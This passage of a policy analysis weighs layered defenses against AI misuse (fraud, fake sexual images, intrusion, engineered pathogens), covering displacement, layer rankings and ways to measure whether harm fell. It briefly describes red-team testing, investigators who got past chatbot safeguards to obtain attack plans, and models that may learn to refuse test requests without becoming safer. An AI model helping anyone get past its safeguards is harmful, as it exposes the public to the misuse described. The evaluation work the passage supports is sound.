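The pairs least likely to fail together mostly combine a layer on the model with one outside it, so a defender limited to two layers should usually choose one of each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes a similar division between technical and societal safeguards. Even two layers that overlap can be worth having, since *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is surely right that no single technique guarantees enough safety.

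Multiplying the layers' failure rates also works only if the offender must get past both layers. An intruder who can use either an unpatched flaw or a stolen password needs only one to work. If the defense against each lets 20 percent of intruders through, and the two fail independently, 36 percent get in. In such cases, a defender gains most by strengthening the weaker defense.

### What lawful users lose

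Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff justifies even a blunt measure when a capability's misuses do far more harm than its legitimate uses do good. Their example is DeepNude, an app that removed women's clothes from photographs. A complete ban deprives lawful users of almost nothing. A general image editor has many legitimate uses, so any restriction on it has to be much better targeted.

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot when misuse is rare. In 2023 OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. On a service where one request in 10,000 is a misuse, a filter with those error rates would be worth using only if the average misuse did at least about 3,500 times as much harm as the average legitimate request did good. For the more accurate filter in the earlier example, the figure is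 about 110 times.

Overlap between layers makes the tradeoff worse. Suppose two filters each catch 80 percent of misuses and each wrongly block a different 1 percent of legitimate requests. Together they block 2 percent of legitimate requests, but the second filter catches fewer additional misuses the more it overlaps with the first.

| Filter | Additional misuses caught | Harm of a misuse needed to justify it, relative to the value of a legitimate request |
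|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 125 times |
| Second, if independent of the first | 16% | 625 times |
| Second, if it mostly misses the same misuses | 4% | 2,500 times |

This slightly understates the value of overlapping filters, because they would probably also block many of the same legitimate requests. Still, a company should judge a new filter by what it adds to the existing ones rather than by its accuracy when tested alone.

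The same calculation should account for switching. The last part of Anderljung and Hazell's formula is the measure's effect on a misuse it catches, and 1 − *sr* is a reasonable estimate of that effect. If 70 percent of blocked offenders switch to something 95 percent as harmful, the effect is only about a third of what the company intended, and the first filter's threshold rises from 125 to about 370.

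### Speed and durability

Some layers work immediately but later lose their effect, while others take years to build and last longer. Suppose an access limit immediately prevents half of the harm from intrusions, but only for a year, until an open-weight model catches up. A patching program takes two years to set up and then prevents 30 percent of the harm each year. Over five years, the access limit prevents half a year's worth of harm and the patching program prevents nine-tenths of a year's worth. Patching prevents more harm in total but none in the first two years, so the defender has good reason to start both at the same time.

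Past measures have varied just as much in how long their effects lasted. Booter seizures had an effect for weeks, closing two big suppliers of drug ingredients for up to 18 months, and car immobilizers for about ten years.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains why limits on AI models tend to become less effective over time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so governments can track the few companies able to pay for it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Misuse depends on these fixed levels. An intruder who wants to break into a power company needs only a model good enough for that job, even if much better models exist.

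### A ranking for each misuse

The rankings below are judgments that combine all of these considerations. The confidence column refers to a layer's place in the order, not to the size of its effect.

| Misuse | Layers in order of priority | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk online fraud | 1. Payment delays and closure of receiving accounts, with banks liable for losses | Accounts are scarce, and the checks work whoever wrote the message | Moderate |
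| | 2. Phishing-resistant sign-in and call-back rules | Better fakes don't weaken them | Moderate |
| | 3. Monitoring by AI companies | Can alert banks, but offenders open new accounts | Low |
| | 4. Refusals and filters | Other models write well enough | High |
| Sexual images of real people | 1. Refusals, with warnings, on popular image tools | The tool does nearly all the work, and lawful users lose little | Moderate |
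| | 2. Removal of undressing apps from stores, search results and payment systems | Casual users may not look further | Low |
| | 3. Quick removal of images and consequences for local offenders | Works whatever tool made the image, but only after publication | Moderate |
| | 4. Protection of photographs | Leaves the work to victims and misses most copies | High |
| Software intrusion | 1. Automatic patches, phishing-resistant sign-in and limits inside networks | They work with or without AI | High |
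| | 2. Temporary limits on the strongest models | They give defenders time | Low |
| | 3. Account monitoring and bans | They catch some intruders, but stolen accounts are cheap | Low |
| | 4. Broad filters on security questions | They slow beginners but also block defenders | Moderate |
| Deliberately made pathogen | 1. Screening of all DNA orders and customers, with checks on laboratories for hire | Most attackers need outside supplies whatever model they use | Low |
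| | 2. Filters, vetted access and training-data filtering for the strongest models | Substitutes are still worse | Low |
| | 3. Early detection, vaccines and cleaner air | They work even against states, but take years to build | Low |
| | 4. Punishment and liability | Attackers may not care, and companies can't pay for an epidemic | Moderate |

For fraud, the ranking depends on how good the substitutes are. Suppose bank checks block half of the harm, and half of the blocked fraudsters switch to another method that brings in 70 percent as much money. The checks then reduce harm by about 33 percent. Refusals that also block half of the harm reduce it by only 7 percent if 90 percent of fraudsters switch to a model that is 95 percent as good. Refusals would rank above bank checks only if the next best model or human writer brought in less than about 39 percent as much. That could happen for a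 time if only a few companies offered a new ability, such as holding a convincing phone conversation in a relative's voice. Bank checks could also rank below refusals if nearly all fraudsters could collect the money through cryptocurrency instead.

Anderljung and Hazell similarly suggest that the most effective measures against phishing may be systems that flag suspicious messages to the recipient, whether or not AI wrote them.

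For sexual images, the ranking depends mostly on how many blocked users switch to another app. Suppose refusals on popular tools block 80 percent of the harm and another app is 90 percent as good. Refusals then reduce harm by 58 percent if 30 percent of blocked users switch, but by only 15 percent if 90 percent do. If quick removal cut the harm from all images by 30 percent, whatever tool made them, it would reduce harm more than refusals once more than about 69 percent of blocked users switched. Extortionists probably already switch at a higher rate than that, so for extortion, payment companies and the police should rank above the image tools.

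For intrusion, the weak assumption is that organizations will install the protection. In the earlier example of a model that makes intruders 1.5 times as successful, restriction prevents a third of successful attacks even when everyone switches. Patches and sign-in keys that stop 60 percent of attacks where organizations use them must cover about 56 percent of likely targets to prevent as many, and more if gangs move to unprotected targets. In a sector where few organizations can patch quickly, such as small hospitals, limits on the strongest models could therefore rank first for as long as those limits last.

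### Why the pathogen ranking is so uncertain

Nobody can test the pathogen ranking against a record of past cases, so the main quantitative evidence is expert opinion. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median estimates were:

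| Situation in 2028 | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed and better-protected models and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The experts thus expected the combined measures to remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI added. This is a good reason to use both layers, but we can't rank them from these figures, which don't separate the effect of protecting models from that of screening orders.

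The experts' forecasting record is also a reason for caution. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. They then overestimated how much AI would help novices with real laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. When the 65 who answered a second survey learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell slightly, from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent.

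Parry and colleagues also considered more worrying trial results. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. A perfect restriction on AI could at most return the risk to 0.3 percent, preventing about 57 percent of the total risk in the milder case and 77 percent in the more severe one. The actual trial found no detectable gain from AI, so on that result a perfect restriction would prevent very little.

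These figures suggest that the ranking would reverse if AI raised the total risk enough. Suppose order screening stopped half of all attacks, whatever model the attackers used. A perfect restriction on models would reduce risk more than screening once AI more than doubled the total risk, which is roughly what the forecasters would infer from a fivefold gain in the laboratory. With an imperfect restriction, AI would have to raise the risk further before the ranking reversed. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents, which neither layer was designed to prevent.

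The respondents didn't expect such a gain soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Both figures may be too low, since the older models gave bad advice. Zhang warns that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise that used to be a natural barrier to dangerous experiments. A new trial with current models would therefore be more useful for setting priorities than another survey.

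If we assume instead that states are the most likely attackers, detection, vaccines and clean air would rank highest. Most of the money should then go to these measures because they limit an outbreak.

### Models first or resilience first

Many people who work on AI policy debate the more general question of whether to concentrate on restricting models or on making society harder to harm. Toner summarizes the argument for restriction as follows. Advanced AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and enough people want to do this that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them, and one success could be catastrophic, so, the argument goes, governments must prevent wide access to the models. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, propose tracking advanced computer chips, preventing theft of the models, and building in technical safeguards.

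Restriction can take effect quickly because only a few companies make the strongest models. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances enormously, and that transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough". Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow stricter rules but might also gain if they held back competitors. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also gives weight to decisions about models, examining how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack.

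The opposing side accepts that AI is powerful but doubts that anyone can keep it scarce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They favor a broad portfolio of defenses but argue that resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, is the most neglected part and "must become central". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued that restricting capabilities becomes less feasible as more developers acquire them, so society also needs ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses.

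Kapoor and Narayanan explained their reasons more fully earlier in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limits on nuclear weapons were enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so restricting it gains a few months at most. To gain more, governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, which would give officials lasting control over what people may publish. A single advance that made training cheaper could then undo the effort. By contrast, companies dealt with earlier waves of computer worms by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and patching faster, without restricting access to computers.

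That history is less comforting than it sounds, because teenagers could bring down major websites before the defenses improved. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also concede that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* partly blames AI safety researchers, arguing that their instinct for restriction has led them to neglect other solutions.

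Part of the disagreement is about labels. Kapoor and Narayanan list better screening of DNA orders as a form of resilience, although it is also a restriction at a chokepoint. Toner lists it among the defenses to prepare, and many who want limits on models support it too. Both sides could therefore accept ranking screening first among the defenses against pathogens.

Neither general priority suits all four misuses. The case for resilience is strongest for fraud and ordinary intrusion, where offenders have good substitute tools and protection works against every offender. It is weakest for sexual images, because nobody can harden a person's appearance against misuse, and a refusal on a popular tool prevents harm that removing the images later can only limit. For pathogens, a few months' delay may be very valuable, but only if someone uses the time to prepare.

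Toner proposes a compromise on this basis. She calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and better forecasts can help defenders start earlier. Temporary restriction is useful in this plan because it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure, screen supplies, monitor disease and stockpile protective equipment.

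The speed of AI progress is the main uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how fast AI will advance, and predicts that it will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Toner admits that her plan might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. But very fast progress would also shorten the time that most restrictions work, so it doesn't clearly favor restricting models unless governments can also slow developers who haven't agreed to any limits.

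Some defenses also need a longer buffer than others. Anthropic estimated that other companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time for organizations to fix many known flaws, but far too little to equip public buildings with better ventilation or develop vaccines against whole families of viruses. Governments that want those protections have to fund them before anyone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

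## Checking whether harm fell

The rankings depend on estimates of how many offenders a layer stops and how many of them switch, so anyone who adopts a layer needs to check whether harm then falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted important gaps in the evidence on how well technical safeguards work in the real world. Companies publish a good deal about their safeguards, but mostly how often they are triggered.

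### Activity and outcomes

Refused requests, closed accounts and flagged orders measure activity rather than outcomes, which are the harms themselves, such as money lost, fake nudes in circulation or systems broken into. Activity is much easier to count because the defender's own software records it, but the count can rise when a defense is failing.

Counts of refusals and bans are poor measures of whether harm fell, partly because some offenders keep trying. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success, a persistent offender will be refused about 13 times on average before succeeding. A hundred such offenders would all succeed, and the company could report about 1,300 refusals. GAO's investigators triggered the safeguards on all four platforms and still obtained four attack plans. Similarly, one offender who keeps opening new accounts can add 20 bans to the total. Counts also rise when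 more people attempt the offense or when a filter blocks more harmless requests, and they can fall because offenders have given up.

A company can learn more from its counts by measuring how much it misses. Suppose testers secretly open 50 accounts that behave like fraudsters' accounts, and the company catches 20 of them, or 40 percent. If it banned 400 real fraudsters in the same month, there were probably about 1,000 on the service. Suppose a year later it bans 600 in a month. If it now catches 75 percent of the test accounts, the number of fraudsters has fallen to about 800, but if it still catches 40 percent, the number has risen to about 1,500. Real fraudsters probably hide better than testers do, so these estimates may be too low.

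### Separating a layer's effect from everything else

Fraud losses might fall because of a new filter, a bank's new checks or a police raid. To credit the filter, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Many evaluations don't attempt this. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of focused policing, 25 of which compared crime before and after with no control area.

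The best design available to an AI company is a staged rollout, which gives a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of accounts first and compares the two halves. The comparison misleads if offenders move between halves. Suppose each half would have had 100 frauds without a filter. The filter stops 40 in its half, but 20 of the blocked fraudsters keep opening accounts until one lands in the unfiltered half. The company then counts 60 frauds in one half and 120 in the other, so the filter seems to have halved fraud, but the total fell by only 10 percent, from 200 to 180. Rolling out the safeguard country by country would reduce this problem, though with few countries chance differences matter more. If a safeguard is meant to stop people from making pathogens, no company should withhold it from half its users for the sake of an experiment.

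When a change affects a whole group at once, evaluators can look for a comparison group that it didn't affect. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this for the House of Representatives' passage of the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and the closure of the site MrDeepfakes a week later. For each of three other sites that host fake sexual images, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of other pornography categories that had together followed the same trend as the fake images before the events.

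Afterward, activity rose above the comparison on all three sites. One site's section for fakes gained 737 posts a week, and another site's AI category gained 103. An adult request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained 3,294. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites, though they also see overall growth. Their figures suggest that growth accounted for more of the change. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if all that activity had moved to the first site, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase there. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than average in its last months, but improving image tools seem a likelier cause of most of the rise. Ordinary pornography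 would not have grown with those tools, so it was a poor comparison. Many evaluations of AI misuse will have the same problem, because the technology keeps improving, which affects the offense under study but not the comparison group.

The timing also makes the law's effect hard to isolate. Activity on the first site began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline for a British online safety law. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, so the study doesn't measure the effect of that requirement.

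Without a comparison group, evaluators can use an interrupted time series, which compares counts after a change with the earlier trend and seasonal pattern. The results can mislead if something else affects the counts at the same time. Vu and colleagues faced this problem with the booter seizures of December 2022, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. They used four sets of attack records and estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, as well. The percentages below are converted from their models' coefficients.

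| Source of attack counts | Main weakness | After the December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | Record only one type of attack | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | Record only one type of attack | −43% | +24%, possibly chance |
| Netscout, a security company (same type of attack) | Omits less severe attacks | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own websites | Sellers may exaggerate | −13% | −9%, possibly chance |

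In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much during the Christmas when there were no seizures. The estimates are also imprecise. The first figure is 39 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 62 percent. Vu and colleagues accept that the seizures alone may have reduced attacks by less than the totals suggest.

Another comparison, however, suggests that the seizures had some effect. Netscout also recorded a type of attack less closely associated with booters. That type and the booters' usual type both fell at Christmas 2021, but only the booters' usual type clearly fell after the seizures.

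AI companies often introduce new safeguards together with a new model, so a time series measures the combined effect of the new capabilities and the new safeguards. To measure a safeguard's effect separately, a company could add it to an existing model a few weeks before releasing the next one.

### The displacement quotient

None of these designs automatically measures how much harm moved elsewhere. In *The geographical movement of a crime*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) describe a statistic for this, the weighted displacement quotient, which they used to evaluate burglary prevention schemes in Britain. It requires crime counts before (0) and after (1) an intervention for three areas: the treated area A, a nearby area B to which crime might move, and a control area C.

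(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected every area. Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, crimes in B rise from 50 to 60, and crimes in C stay at 200:

(60/200 − 50/200) ÷ (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 ÷ −0.20 = −0.25

B had 10 more crimes and A had 40 fewer, so a quarter of the gain was displaced. A result of −1 means that displacement cancels the gain, and a result below −1 means that it outweighs the gain. A positive result means that crime also fell in B, which is called a diffusion of benefits.

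Guerette's police guide includes a companion measure, the total net effect, which estimates the number of crimes prevented across A and B. In this example it is 30. The guide also describes a real project in Lancashire, England, where crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target neighborhood and from 178 to 157 in the displacement area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The quotient is about 0.26, and the total net effect is about 131 crimes prevented.

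The quotient comes without a margin of error, so small numbers are easy to misread. If crimes occur independently, chance alone will typically make two counts of around 50 to 60 differ by about 10. In the invented example, the fall in A is probably real, but the displacement might not be. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* makes the related point that researchers usually design studies to detect the main effect, so the studies are poorly suited to detecting displacement. The quotient also becomes meaningless if A barely changes. If crimes in A had fallen only to 98, the same rise in B would have given a quotient of −5.

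According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, the three areas can be systems, groups of facilities or methods of offending, as well as places. For AI misuse, A is the service that adds a layer, B is the most likely substitute, and C is a similar service that neither the layer nor the blocked offenders affect.

| New layer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam filter on a chatbot | Frauds that used this chatbot | Frauds that used a rival with weaker safeguards | Frauds that used a similar chatbot in a separate language market |
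| Refusals on an image app | Fake nudes made with this app | Fake nudes made on undressing websites | Fake nudes made with an app in a separate language market |
| Bank delays on transfers | Scam losses by bank transfer | Scam losses through cryptocurrency exchanges | Scam transfers in a similar country without delays |

Evaluators should choose B by its function, in line with Ife and colleagues' idea that online places can be close in function. They should also keep B small, because ten extra frauds are easy to notice on one rival service but not among 10,000 across the whole market, where chance alone moves the total by about 100. C is the hardest to find, because almost any comparable service is also a possible substitute.

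The larger obstacle is missing data. Victims rarely know which model an offender used, and each AI company sees only its own users. If blocked offenders move to an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody counts them, and the quotient will look better than it should. The bank version is easier to calculate because payment firms know how each payment was made. Calculating the AI versions would require companies to share data with an independent body, or police to record which tools they find when they arrest offenders.

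### Indicators of harm

Five kinds of data could supply the counts, and each has its own bias.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of illicit services | Sellers, researchers who archive forums | Demand and quality affect prices too |
| Victim surveys | Mostly national statistics offices | Miss people who don't know they are victims |
| Fraud losses | Banks, payment firms, police | Miss unreported cases, and a few huge cases dominate |
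| Incident databases | Nonprofits and researchers | Follow news coverage |
| Company reports | AI companies | Include only what a company detects and chooses to publish |

Hughes and colleagues proposed tracking prices, which are useful because offenders set them without regard to how a defender will look. But a price can rise either because supply is scarce or because demand has grown. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, for example, but many forum users wanted cheap accounts simply because they kept reaching their usage limits. The price of an account therefore depends on the company's subscription terms as well as on how many accounts it bans. Only a higher price combined with fewer sales suggests that a layer is working, and researchers can see advertisements much more easily than sales.

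Victim surveys include people who never told the police or their bank, so they are probably the best measure of common fraud. They work poorly for rarer offenses. If 150 people in a national survey report a certain kind of scam one year, the number has to fall by about 23 percent the next year before the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Surveys also miss people who don't know that a fake nude of them is circulating.

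Banks count money precisely, but a few large cases can account for most of the total losses. The $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026 was about seven times the $893 million in AI-related fraud losses that victims reported to the FBI for all of 2025. Evaluators should also look at the number of victims and the typical loss. The FBI's figure also depends on victims noticing that a fraudster used AI. As cloned voices improve, fewer will notice, so reports of AI fraud could fall while the fraud increases. Total fraud, with or without AI, is a safer measure, and it also includes fraud by offenders who switch to another tool.

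Incident databases rely heavily on news reports. The first fraud with a cloned voice made headlines, but the thousandth probably won't, so a database can show a decline when an offense has only stopped being news. Incident databases and company reports are both good for spotting new kinds of misuse but bad for measuring trends.

Evaluators can partly compensate for biased indicators by combining ones whose biases differ. Vu and colleagues did this with attack counts from decoy servers, a security company and the booters themselves. The counts could be wrong for different reasons, but all three showed that attacks fell only briefly, which is more convincing than any one count.

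### When the harm is too rare to count

Counting outcomes cannot show whether a defense against deliberately made pathogens works. Suppose the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 percent, the experts' median estimate, and a new layer halves it. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would then be 98.5 percent instead of 97.0 percent. Those chances are so close that a government would learn almost nothing about the layer from a decade without an epidemic. Waiting for enough epidemics to compare is unacceptable.

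Defenders can instead test whether each layer works. In a covert test purchase, someone poses as a customer and tries to buy what an attacker would need, as researchers did with DNA suppliers. The sample has to be large enough, because if ten suppliers all refuse a test order, as many as 26 percent of all suppliers might still fill one, compared with about 3 percent if 100 refuse. Testers should also choose suppliers at random and give them no warning, or the results will mostly reflect the most careful firms.

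A red-team test applies the same idea to a model. Skilled people try to get past its safeguards, usually at the developer's request. Determined testers nearly always succeed eventually, so it is more useful to record how long they took, how much skill they needed and whether anyone noticed them than whether they succeeded. A developer should repeat the test after each major change with new testers of similar skill, because the original testers will have learned from their first attempt. It should also keep some test requests out of training, or the model may learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general.

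Testing each layer separately can't show whether the layers fail together. To find out, a government could commission an exercise in which several teams each try to get planning help from a model and then order a harmless stand-in for dangerous DNA. The share of teams that get past both layers is the combined failure rate. This rate isn't the probability of an attack, because testers don't fear prison and may not have a real attacker's skills or resources.

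Near misses are attempts that got past at least one layer before something stopped them. Unlike tests, they involve real offenders, and aviation regulators have long collected reports of close calls for a similar reason. The number of near misses is an activity count and can rise just because people report more of them. How far each attempt got is more informative. For example, stopping ten would-be attackers only when they order DNA is a worse sign than stopping ten at their first request to a model.

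AI companies hold much of this information and decide what to pass on. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a lawsuit involving a victim's family and OpenAI. The family alleges that about a dozen OpenAI employees saw a user's posts as an imminent threat and recommended alerting Canadian police, but that the company's leaders declined. OpenAI said the activity hadn't met its internal threshold for a police referral. If every company sets its own threshold, outsiders can't compare reports across companies or tell whether near misses are becoming more common. A shared threshold set by a regulator would help with both.
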